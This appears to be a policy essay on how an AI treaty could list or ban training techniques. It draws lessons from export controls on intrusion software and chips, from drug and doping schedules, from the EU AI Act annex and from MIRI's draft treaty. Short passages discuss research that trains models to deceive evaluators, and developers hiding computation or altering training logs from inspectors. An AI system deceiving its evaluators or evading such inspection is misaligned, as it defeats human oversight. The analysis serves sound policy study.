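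Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members have found it much harder to reach consensus on new subjects. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions, although members still made incremental updates. They can't easily remove Russia. According to an analysis summarised in the trade publication WorldECR (2024), Russia would neither vote for its own removal nor leave, because membership lets it veto proposals that could harm its interests. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, one objector can force a vote but can't prevent one.

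Other members have responded by writing matching entries into their national laws. In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American dual-use controls, created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls on certain emerging technologies. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted eleven like-minded countries that had adopted or announced such controls: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. The exception makes trade with the United States easier, which gives countries a reason to copy the entries without a treaty.

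By 2026 this had become an established second system. Hamamoto's *Wassenaar Arrangement Under Strain* lists several ways around the deadlock, including the American framework, a "500 series" of entries in the EU's list, and changes to Japan's catch-all controls. The two systems can appear in a single legal document. The UK government's notice to exporters *NTE 2025/13* (2025) announces both routine Wassenaar updates and an amendment to a national entry that Britain has had since April 2024.

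An AI agreement probably could not copy this solution. Allies can restrict what they sell to a rival without its consent, but they need its consent to restrict what it trains in its own data centres. An agreement between rivals therefore needs a procedure that works when the rival takes part.

### The entry on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Arrangement's members added controls on "intrusion software" because they were concerned about companies that sold governments the means to break into the phones and computers of dissidents and journalists. The definition has two parts. First, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", such as a sandbox that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Second, it must extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path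 of execution so that the program runs instructions from outside.

Entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 covered the equipment and software for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communicating with it, and entry 4.E.1.c covered "technology" for developing it. The members did not list intrusion software itself, so a traveller with an infected laptop exported nothing on the list. The aim was to regulate the supplier's control system and know-how instead of every copy of a virus.

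Security researchers said that the entries covered their ordinary work, and the wording gave them a good case. Suppose a researcher in France finds a flaw in an American company's web browser. To show that the flaw matters, she writes a short program, called an exploit, that escapes the browser's sandbox and opens the calculator. The exploit is intrusion software because it defeats a protective countermeasure and runs outside instructions. Her explanation of how she built it is technology for developing intrusion software, so she exports a controlled item when she emails it to the company to help fix the browser.

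A criminal's exploit would work the same way, differing only in who receives it and what they do next. The exemption for public information made the problem worse, because the researcher could publish the exploit to everyone, including criminals, without a licence, but might need one to warn the company privately.

European governments adopted the entries first. In the United States, BIS published a draft rule in May 2015 that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for products that included or supported previously unknown exploits. BIS received more than 260 comments. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, since its security staff work in many countries and discuss exploits constantly. Under American law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague also counts as an export,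 even if both people work in the same office. BIS withdrew the draft, and in 2016 the US government asked the other members to reopen the entries, but they couldn't agree that year.

In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to use "command and control" in place of "operation" and "communication with". The new term describes the systems an attacker uses to direct software on a victim's machine. The members exempted software limited to installing updates that the owner has authorised, since ordinary updaters also change how programs run. They also exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls. The Arrangement defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them.

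The correction exempted the researcher in France because of who would receive her know-how, so reading her code isn't enough to tell whether the exemption applies. The exemption covers only know-how, so the tools for generating and delivering intrusion software stayed on the list. The members added a note that the exemption does not reduce governments' right to check compliance.

The entry's first wording covered many people who defend against intrusion software as well as the companies that sell it. Correcting it took four years, and the United States did not bring its own version into force until March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. The entry was still useful. Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a seller of surveillance software, in 2016, and a guide from SIPRI (2026) still presents the Wassenaar standards as tools for controlling commercial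 intrusion products.

AI safety research has the same problem. Researchers deliberately train models, usually small ones, to deceive so that they can test methods of detecting deception. An entry on "training a model to mislead its evaluators" would cover these experiments along with the conduct it was meant to stop. The drafters could exempt research, but a developer with something to hide could call almost any training run research. In the intrusion case, the identity of the recipient provided at least some outside evidence of purpose, but an experiment inside one company may have no recipient to provide such evidence.

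### Chips designed to fit the limit

The American chip rules began with a cleaner kind of entry. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of chips that met two numerical conditions together. One was a measure now called total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{operations per second (in trillions)} \times \text{bit length}$$

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes, and the highest result across the different sizes counts. Unlike the Wassenaar formula, this one fully counts operations on the short numbers that AI training uses. A chip was controlled if its result reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, met both conditions. It performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its link runs at exactly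 600 gigabytes a second.

Within about a month Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, with the same processing performance and a link of 400 gigabytes a second. It later slowed the link of its more powerful H100 to make the H800. Both were legal because the controls applied only to chips that met both the processing and link-speed thresholds.

In October 2023, BIS changed the conditions, required exporters to notify it about some chips just below the limit, and exempted chips for consumer products, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. The link speed no longer counted. A chip was now controlled if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a high "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The density test was meant to stop buyers from assembling a powerful machine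 out of many small chips, each below the main limit.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the notification tier began for chips of its density. The following table uses Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Restricted under the 2022 limits? | Restricted under the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
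| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |

The H20 does arithmetic far more slowly than the H100 but reads its memory faster. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can generate text with a finished model. Reinforcement learning also requires generating a lot of text, so the H20 was more useful for AI than one would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or link speeds. That summer it agreed to let sales resume.

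In January 2026 BIS added memory speed to the published limits, this time to relax them. The Compute Law Blog gives the new limits as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS would review direct exports to China of chips below both limits case by case instead of presuming refusal. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that benefited, and reports conditions including a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on volume. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so it looks as if officials set the limits to fit products they had already decided to allow. The H200 has more than three times the TPP that triggered the restrictions in 2022. Chips had improved a good deal since then, but the limits changed mainly because of trade policy.

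The problem with each set of chip limits was that it left out something the buyer valued, and a capable engineering team needed only months to find it. There was little dispute about whether a particular chip was above or below a limit.

### What a redesign costs the buyer

The thresholds still had an effect, because a chip redesigned to stay under them is normally a worse chip. It takes roughly seven H20s to match the arithmetic performance of one H100, and every extra chip takes up space, uses power and costs money. Even the mildly slowed H800 required workarounds. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them, its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication with the others. Introl, which sells data-centre services, reports that the controls widened the gap in computing power between the United States and China.

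How well this defence works depends on what the limit measures. The 2022 limits cut the A100's link speed by a third but didn't reduce its arithmetic speed. DeepSeek trained a very strong model anyway, although this took engineering effort. Under the 2023 limits, buyers lost about 85 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed and kept all of its memory speed. A limit therefore works best when it restricts a property that the buyer needs and can't replace with another.

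The same reasoning applies to training techniques. A ban with substitutes can still be worthwhile if the best substitute is much slower or less effective, and researchers can measure that by training models both ways. But a developer can change a training method far more cheaply than a company can design a chip, and can do it in secret. Nvidia had to advertise the A800 to sell it, so American officials could read its specifications, whereas a developer can use a substitute training method without publishing any details.

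### Model weights and rented chips

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing worldwide. It also created an entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain AI models. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* notes that the rule took effect on 13 January but that exporters generally had until 15 May to comply. In May, before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the entry provides no evidence about whether officials could have policed transfers of model weights.

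The withdrawal of 4E091 was untidy. BIS didn't formally remove the entry until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so it stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for about eighteen months. The withdrawal also made companies unsure about an older rule. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a subsidiary elsewhere. Firms asked whether that requirement had lapsed too, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group*. BIS confirmed that it was still in force in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026. If the parties to an AI agreement suspend an entry, they should specify at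 once what happens to the rest of the text.

A Chinese company could still rent restricted chips in another country's data centre. Controls on physical shipments left this gap because no chip reached the company. By January 2026, Introl reports, the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close it. BIS issued an interim final rule in November, which BIS (2026) presents as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries.

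The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 760 H100s. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips for European customers may need a licence to switch them to Chinese ones. The government filed the text for public inspection on 16 November and it took effect on 19 November, with public comments to follow. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. A treaty body would rarely act so quickly, but the rule does set a deadline for work already under way, which the chemical weapons treaty did not do.

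The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether the government would add them together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers. An operator could, for example, keep about 750 H100s at each of several sites and normally run the sites independently. If a customer then trained one model across all of them with a method that exchanges updates only occasionally, an inspector could still easily count the chips at each site, but whether the sites were "linked" would depend on how the training method worked.

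## How drug and doping lists deal with new substitutes

Nvidia needed only months to design a chip that fell below each American export limit. Makers of illegal drugs do much the same far more often, because a small change to a listed molecule can produce an unlisted drug with a similar effect. Drug control therefore provides the largest record of substitutes for listed items and of attempts to ban them in advance. Sports authorities face the same problem with performance-enhancing drugs, and their list prohibits methods, such as blood transfusion, as well as substances.

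### Listing drugs one at a time

Two UN treaties, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971, control drugs by listing them in schedules. An expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) reviews the evidence that a drug causes harm and recommends whether to list it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body with 53 member states, then votes. Adding a drug takes a simple majority under the 1961 treaty and two-thirds of the members under the 1971 treaty, so no single state has a veto.

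International control of N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene, for example, took effect 20 to 23 months after the drug emerged. A table of newly emerged drugs from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) dates this synthetic opioid, one of the nitazenes, to the third quarter of 2024. According to UNODC, WHO's committee reviewed it on 20–22 October 2025. The Commission voted to list it in March 2026, and the listing took effect on 29 May 2026, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026). For a synthetic cannabinoid that the Commission listed at the same meeting, control began only on 25 November, because the 1971 treaty gives governments another 180 days.

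UNODC (2026) estimates that a new drug stays on a national market for less than two years on average. The average drug would therefore be disappearing from the market by the time its listing took effect, although WHO tries to select drugs that have spread and persisted.

Governments had reported 1,525 "new psychoactive substances" to UNODC by 6 August 2026, 110 of them for the first time in 2025/26. The term means drugs that the two treaties did not cover when the drugs first appeared. The Commission listed five new substances in March 2025 (UNODC, *Five NPS and one medicine "scheduled" at the 68th Session*, 2025) and three in March 2026 (UNODC, *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session*, 2026).

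These numbers make the schedules look worse than they are. Countries reported only 698 of the 1,525 drugs in 2025/26, so more than half had apparently disappeared or become too rare to notice. A committee on AI techniques could ignore most new research papers and focus on methods that several developers had adopted. But it would first have to find out which methods those were, without anything like the reports that UNODC receives from 155 countries and territories.

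### Listing a family

A legislature can also list a whole family of drugs, as the parties to the chemical weapons treaty did with Novichoks. British drug law has done this since the 1970s, using definitions called generic clauses.

Britain's generic clause for synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of cannabis, needed three revisions in ten years. The government first wrote it in 2009. Manufacturers moved to compounds with different core structures, so the government added a wider definition in 2013 and another in December 2016, for what officials call the "third generation". The 2016 definition also covered many research compounds unrelated to cannabis, and the government narrowed it in 2019.

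The United States wrote a family entry for relatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issued a temporary order that put them in Schedule I, the strictest American category. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the class contains thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. This seems to have prevented the DEA from making the order permanent through its ordinary procedure. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in July 2025.

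The definition in the U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) covers any chemical that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change. The Attorney General may publish a list of chemicals that qualify, but a chemical's absence from that list does not exempt it. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement by putting a short definition in its annex and letting inspectors add examples to a separate catalogue without a vote by the parties.

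The Act also lets scientists continue their research if the government adds the drug they are studying to Schedule I. They must already be registered for research on Schedule I drugs and must apply within 90 days to cover the new one. An AI agreement could treat unfinished training runs in a similar way.

The Congressional Research Service notes that critics call the fentanyl definition too wide, because it may include chemicals with no effect, and too narrow, because it leaves out dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl. Several bills would have created a quick way to stop controlling chemicals that prove harmless. The 2025 Act has no such provision, so the DEA has to use its usual procedure for each one.

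### What makers sold next

Nitazenes began to spread on illegal markets in 2019. Pharmaceutical chemists had invented them as painkillers in the 1950s, and their structure differs so much from fentanyl's that no definition based on fentanyl covers them. China, where many of the suppliers operated, had introduced its own class-wide control on fentanyl-related drugs in May 2019.

Orphines may now be replacing nitazenes in a similar way. China introduced a generic control on nitazenes in July 2025, and UNODC reports that laboratories then detected more orphines, another structurally distinct family of opioids. At least one orphine is more potent than fentanyl in laboratory tests. At the Commission's March 2026 meeting, the American delegate said that "traffickers are adapting" after ten years of international scheduling, and mentioned medetomidine and xylazine (CND Blog, 2026). Vets use both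 as sedatives, so a complete ban would interfere with veterinary care.

It is hard to show that each ban caused the next family of drugs to appear, although the timing and the incentive fit. The American and Chinese controls on fentanyl relatives came only fifteen months apart, which makes their effects hard to separate, and there is no comparable market without either control. Drug reports also depend on what laboratories can identify and choose to look for, as UNODC cautions about its own data, so some of the apparent rise in nitazenes may reflect better testing.

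Deaths are also a poor measure of how well the class-wide control worked. American deaths from synthetic opioids more than doubled between 2018 and 2022, but fentanyl itself caused most of them, and it had been on the schedules for decades. The control could have stopped all new fentanyl relatives without changing that total much.

I still expect the same pattern with AI techniques, because a well-drafted entry that covers a whole family of techniques gives developers a reason to look for a substitute outside that family. Safety researchers may be less familiar with the substitute than with the technique it replaces.

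### Asking whether two drugs are similar

The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 was an earlier American attempt to cover every substitute at once. It treats an unlisted drug intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to a listed drug's, if it has a similar or stronger effect, or if the seller claims or intends such an effect. Prosecutors usually accept that they must prove both a similar structure and an actual, claimed or intended effect.

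The Supreme Court considered the Act in *McFadden v. United States* (2015, reproduced by FindLaw). Stephen McFadden supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. Some of his labels used the Act's language, stating that the contents were "not for human consumption" or contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. A jury convicted him on nine counts. The Supreme Court set aside the appeal court's judgment because the jury instructions didn't fully state what he had to know. The prosecution had to prove that he either knew the law controlled the drugs or knew the features that made them analogues.

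McFadden also argued that the Act would be too vague without a stricter test of knowledge. The Court disagreed, partly because the Act already required proof of knowledge, which makes a vague law less of a threat to people who act innocently. A knowledge requirement would not help an inspector in another state's data centre much, because the inspector would mostly have code and logs, whereas a court can hear witnesses about what a defendant knew.

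Experts can also disagree about whether two drugs are similar when they know both structures exactly. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to one drug because chemists could not agree whether its structure was substantially similar to a listed drug's, or how to decide. According to the Congressional Research Service, the DEA considers prosecuting under the Act potentially less effective than listing a drug specifically.

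### Banning the effect

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 prohibits producing or supplying, for human consumption, any substance that can have a psychoactive effect, whatever its chemical structure. It exempts some substances, such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines, so Parliament in effect replaced a prohibited list with a short approved list.

One aim of the UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 was to end the "cat and mouse" game in which makers altered a drug after each ban. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales had largely ended, with 332 retailers closing or no longer selling the drugs. Use fell considerably among adults, mainly those aged 16 to 24. However, street dealers took over much of the supply, and use in prisons continued or increased.

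New drugs also kept appearing, although the evidence came from a small number of samples. The Home Office suggests that makers still had reasons to invent them. Britain's older drug law, which lists the drugs it controls, has heavier penalties than the newer one, so makers still had reason to avoid its lists. They also sell in other countries, each with its own laws. Developers could likewise have reasons to keep inventing substitute techniques under an AI agreement that only some states had joined.

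The review draws only cautious conclusions about what the ban caused, because the ban applied to the whole country at once, which left no comparison group, and the government listed the third-generation cannabinoids separately seven months later. Drug-related deaths involving these substances fell in England and Wales but rose in Scotland. A later review, *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (Humphries, 2022), identifies a gap between politically expedient legislation and real reductions in harm.

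The wording held up in early court cases. Defendants argued that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was an exempt medicine or was not psychoactive, and the courts rejected both arguments. An AI rule of this kind would be based on outcomes, so it would cover every substitute technique. But inspectors would depend on evaluations, which are much less settled than laboratory tests of whether a drug acts on the brain.

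### The anti-doping list

Every year, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) revises its list of substances and methods that athletes may not use. Its executive committee approved the 2026 edition on 11 September 2025, and the edition took effect on 1 January 2026 (WADA, 2025). The interval gives athletes time to check their medicines and apply for exemptions, according to *The 2026 Prohibited List* from UKAD, the British anti-doping agency.

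Parties to the Council of Europe's anti-doping treaty can keep up with these revisions because the list is an appendix, which their monitoring group can update by written procedure. *The 2025 Prohibited List* (Council of Europe, 2024) records that the group approved that year's edition on 18 December 2024, two weeks before it took effect. An AI treaty could adopt a technical body's list in the same way, although rival governments would have to trust that body more than most now trust any AI institution.

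Several sections of WADA's *Prohibited List 2026* (2025) extend to substances with "a similar chemical structure or similar biological effect(s)". Sports authorities used an earlier version of this approach in 2003, when a coach anonymously sent American officials a syringe containing THG, a steroid that no list named and existing tests missed. Because the rules already covered related substances, the authorities could punish athletes whose samples contained THG, but only after the coach had supplied the syringe.

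Another clause prohibits any drug that the rest of the list does not address and that no government health authority has approved for human treatment. This covers drugs still in development, and nobody has to show that they resemble a listed drug. A matching clause on AI techniques would in effect allow only approved techniques. WADA can rely on medicines regulators, who already examine new drugs for other purposes. No such regulator exists for training techniques, so the parties to an AI agreement would have to create and pay for one.

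Some entries on methods are much more precise than others. One prohibits intravenous infusions of more than 100 millilitres in 12 hours, except during legitimate hospital treatment and similar procedures. Another prohibits "any form of intravascular manipulation of the blood" by physical or chemical means. The gene doping entry covers changes to genes or their expression "by any mechanism", if they could improve performance.

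WADA also prohibits tampering with samples and using drugs that mask other drugs. A similar entry in an AI agreement could prohibit altering training logs or hiding computation from inspectors. It would need fewer updates than the rest of the list, because it would apply no matter which technique the developer was trying to hide.

Methods are harder to detect than drugs. An athlete who stores some of their own blood and reinjects it before a race has put no foreign substance in their body. Anti-doping authorities therefore track each athlete's blood values over time and look for changes that normal physiology can't explain. They also use testimony and documents, which were the basis of the case against the cyclist Lance Armstrong in 2012. Monitoring an AI training run while it happens would serve the same purpose as the repeated blood tests.

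Athletes who need a prohibited drug for a medical condition can apply for a therapeutic use exemption. WADA lets any athlete inhale certain asthma drugs up to a set dose, and it limits the concentration in urine. An athlete who exceeds that limit has to prove, through a controlled study, that a permitted dose caused the result. Similarly, a developer who wanted to use a restricted technique for safety research could apply beforehand and carry the burden of proof. This would avoid some of the problems with a general research exemption.

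WADA can put a drug on a monitoring programme to look for patterns of misuse before banning it. The painkiller tramadol spent several years on the programme. According to Sport Ireland's *Prohibited List 2024*, WADA approved a ban on tramadol in September 2022 that took effect in January 2024. Mile. A Minute.'s *Weight-loss drugs like Ozempic and Mounjaro avoid WADA’s banned list in 2027* (2026) reports that weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic will remain on the programme in 2027. A monitoring category for AI techniques would give a committee evidence about how developers use a method before the committee has to decide whether to ban it.

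WADA can use broad wording partly because athletes are responsible for whatever is in their samples, even if they didn't know about it, and because the usual penalty is suspension from sport. An AI agreement could also count unknowing violations as breaches. But a false accusation between governments could end the agreement, so the parties would probably tolerate much less vagueness than athletes must accept.

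### When are two algorithms similar?

A program can score how closely one molecule resembles another, which gives drug laws that depend on similarity a measurable starting point, even if lawyers then argue about how close is close enough. There is no agreed way to measure how similar two training algorithms are.

Suppose an agreement prohibited reinforcement learning for a certain task, along with "any substantially similar method". A model with weights θ writes an answer *y*, and an automatic checker gives a reward *R* of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest form of reinforcement learning adjusts the weights in the direction that increases the expected reward:

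$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = P(R=1)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid R=1\right]$$

Here π is the probability the model gives an answer. The last expression is an average over correct answers only. Apart from the factor in front, it is the adjustment that supervised fine-tuning makes if the developer collects fresh answers from the model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. An inspector would find fine-tuning code in one program and reinforcement learning code in the other, but comparing the adjustments would show that they point in the same direction.

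In practice, developers often reuse a batch of answers for many adjustments and add refinements, so the two methods gradually diverge. No convention determines when they stop being similar. Similar code can also produce different results. For example, reversing the sign of the reward may change a single character, but it trains the model to give wrong answers.

Comparing methods by their effects instead of their code would not solve the problem, because many unrelated methods can raise a model's score on the same test. A clause that covered all of them would prohibit every way of improving a model at the task.

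An inspector may also be unable to tell from the finished model which method a developer used. In the simple case above, both methods would produce exactly the same weights if the developer used the same answers and matched the size of each adjustment, so the inspector would need evidence from the training run itself.

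## The lists of AI techniques drafted so far

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed defining artificial intelligence by a list of techniques. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that wants states to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in two versions, the second of which includes an approved list for training. Neither list took effect, but readers can still test their wording against real techniques.

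### The annex to the European AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act covered software that was developed with a technique listed in Annex I and could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The annex's three entries were machine learning, including deep learning and reinforcement learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems that apply rules written by people; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

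The annex only determined whether the Act applied to a system and did not ban any techniques. If the Act applied, the developer's duties depended on what the system was for, such as screening job applicants.

The Commission could amend the annex without new legislation. A change would take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objected within three months, and either could extend that period by three months. On paper this is quicker than the procedure for the chemical weapons schedules. However, the Commission could add only techniques with characteristics similar to those already listed. That limit stopped it from widening the law at will, but would have made it harder to add the most troublesome substitutes, which share no structure with anything on the list. The nitazenes that followed fentanyl were substitutes of this kind.

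The main objection was to the last entry. A bank that fits a straight line to its past loans uses a statistical approach, and a delivery firm's route planner uses search and optimisation. Governments in the Council wanted clearer criteria for separating AI from simpler software. There was a decent argument for keeping the entry broad, since a bank can refuse somebody a loan as unfairly with a simple scoring formula as with a neural network. But if the harm doesn't depend on the technique, it is hard to see why the law should list techniques at all.

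In December 2022 the Council deleted the annex and moved a shorter version, without the statistical entry, into the definition. The Parliament preferred a definition that named no techniques. The final Act, in force since August 2024, covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. It mentions techniques only in an explanatory recital, which gives machine learning and logic-based approaches as ways to infer.

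The argument about techniques continued after the list was dropped. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the new definition that go through techniques one by one. It placed some uses of linear and logistic regression outside the definition, while accepting that such models can infer, and warned that nobody can draw up an exhaustive list of what is covered. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which will settle disputed cases. Two rival governments would have no such court, and so no way to settle a disagreement over a word like "infer".

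### MIRI's two drafts

MIRI's draft, which has two versions, is much closer to arms control. The earlier version accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the later one is the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues. Both ban developing superintelligence "by any means" and define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. As in the chemical weapons treaty, the general ban comes first, and more specific limits on training and research support it.

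Article II also avoids the difficulty of proving a developer's purpose. It requires the parties to assume that any AI development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the training limits and lacks the technical body's authorisation. The drawback is that a technical breach, such as using an unlisted method in a medium-sized run, would carry the same presumption as a secret project to build a superintelligence.

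The two versions differ most in how they restrict research and who can change the rules. The book version appears in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with its training and research rules in Articles IV and VIII.

| Subject | Book version | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements to general methods | Restricted if they improve capabilities or efficiency | Restricted if they "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
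| Distributed training | All distributed or decentralised methods, and methods optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored sites, or that developers optimised to evade the thresholds |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer's government reports the code; 30 days without a reply counts as approval | Listed techniques only; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
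| Emergency changes after 30 days | A majority of a 15-member council can keep them | Every council member must agree, starting with the United States and China |

Both versions also restrict research on better AI chips and on how to manufacture them.

The paper's categories are narrower than the book's and would restrict far less research. The paper also permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as drug discovery. But the narrowing depends on adverbs such as "dramatically", and the draft gives no number, so somebody has to decide what counts. In Kaplow's terms, the paper replaces a harsh rule with a milder standard. Under the book version, work that makes training 1 per cent cheaper is restricted because it plainly improves efficiency.

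A threshold of this kind also works badly against gradual progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Twelve unrelated improvements that each make training 10 per cent more efficient would produce about the same result (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). None of them is dramatic on its own, so researchers could lawfully make all twelve, even though Scher and colleagues give this steady accumulation as their first reason for restricting research.

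### What counts as a method

Both versions define "methods used to create frontier models" in the same words. The definition includes architectures, optimizers, tokenizers, data curation and generation, ways of splitting work across chips, training algorithms, and any similar methods invented later. It excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting.

The book's Article VIII uses this definition to specify which improvements are restricted. The paper keeps the definition, but its Article VIII refers instead to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". The whitelist covers "AI methods and techniques", which the draft doesn't define. The natural reading is that all three refer to the same set, but a government defending a questionable training run could argue otherwise. Data curation is the obvious subject for dispute, since a developer could describe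 it as preparation for a training run rather than a technique used in one.

Excluding prompting makes sense if the aim is to let people keep using existing models. It is also practical, because inspectors can monitor training runs in data centres much more easily than they can monitor what millions of users type. But it leaves a good deal off the list. A developer can improve a model's results without changing any parameters by having it write a much longer chain of thought, generating a hundred answers and choosing the best, or connecting it to software tools that let it work for hours. If the developer then trains the model on its own best answers, the parameters change and the definition applies.

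The drafters seem not to have settled how far the research ban should go. The paper's commentary states that the ban would have to cover advances in algorithms for inference (running a finished model) as well as training, but the operative text mentions only training methods. In the same paper, Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence research much by themselves. That judgement has quickly become dated. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect, and considers monitoring what models are asked to do and letting chips run only approved models.

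Scher concedes that an agreement may struggle to define which improvements to training data count, and suggests limiting the share of AI-generated text, the models that may produce it, or the subjects it covers. For example, he says an agreement could cap computer code at 5 per cent of the training data and require a low score on tests of AI research skill, to prevent models from becoming good at AI research.

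The five per cent cap is easy to check once inspectors agree on what counts as code. But because it is a share of the training data, a developer could include more code by adding more of other kinds of data. With the 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens of the largest K2-Horizon model, the cap would allow about 755 billion tokens of code. The overall FLOP limit would eventually stop a developer from adding data, since every extra token uses computation, but an absolute limit on code tokens would be simpler.

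### The whitelist

The AI Technique Whitelist comes closest to an approved list of training techniques in any draft agreement. It applies to runs between two compute thresholds. The draft prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Runs below 10²² FLOP, which 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach in about a week, need no permission. The largest K2-Horizon model, at roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed the upper limit regardless of technique, so the whitelist would govern models considerably smaller than today's leading ones.

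For a run between the thresholds, the developer's government must first report all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the computation, to the Coalition Technical Body, which administers the agreement. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site then check that the code uses only listed techniques. The technical body also approves in advance small changes that engineers may make during the run. Engineers often adjust a run when something goes wrong, and without this provision they might have to stop the chips and wait for approval.

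A developer that uses only approved techniques can still be refused permission. Either inspector can withhold approval or demand modifications, and the draft doesn't limit the grounds. An inspector could refuse, for example, because the other country's developers had been refused the week before. An approved list normally gives companies some certainty in exchange for restricting them, but this one gives them very little.

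The paper gives no examples of what the whitelist would contain. Scher's 2026 paper on verification leaves aside which research to restrict. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, builds on the same regime and again names broad areas, such as research on general-purpose capabilities and distributed training.

Scher suggests a test that could fill the list. Inspectors would check that every algorithm in a monitored run was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. The parties could then start with all the techniques in public use on the day they sign, which would avoid a long negotiation over each one. Unpublished techniques would be harder to handle. An American company with a secret method would have to reveal it to the technical body, and indirectly to China, or stop using it in medium-sized runs. Combinations would also be a problem,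 since a new algorithm often consists of two old ones joined together.

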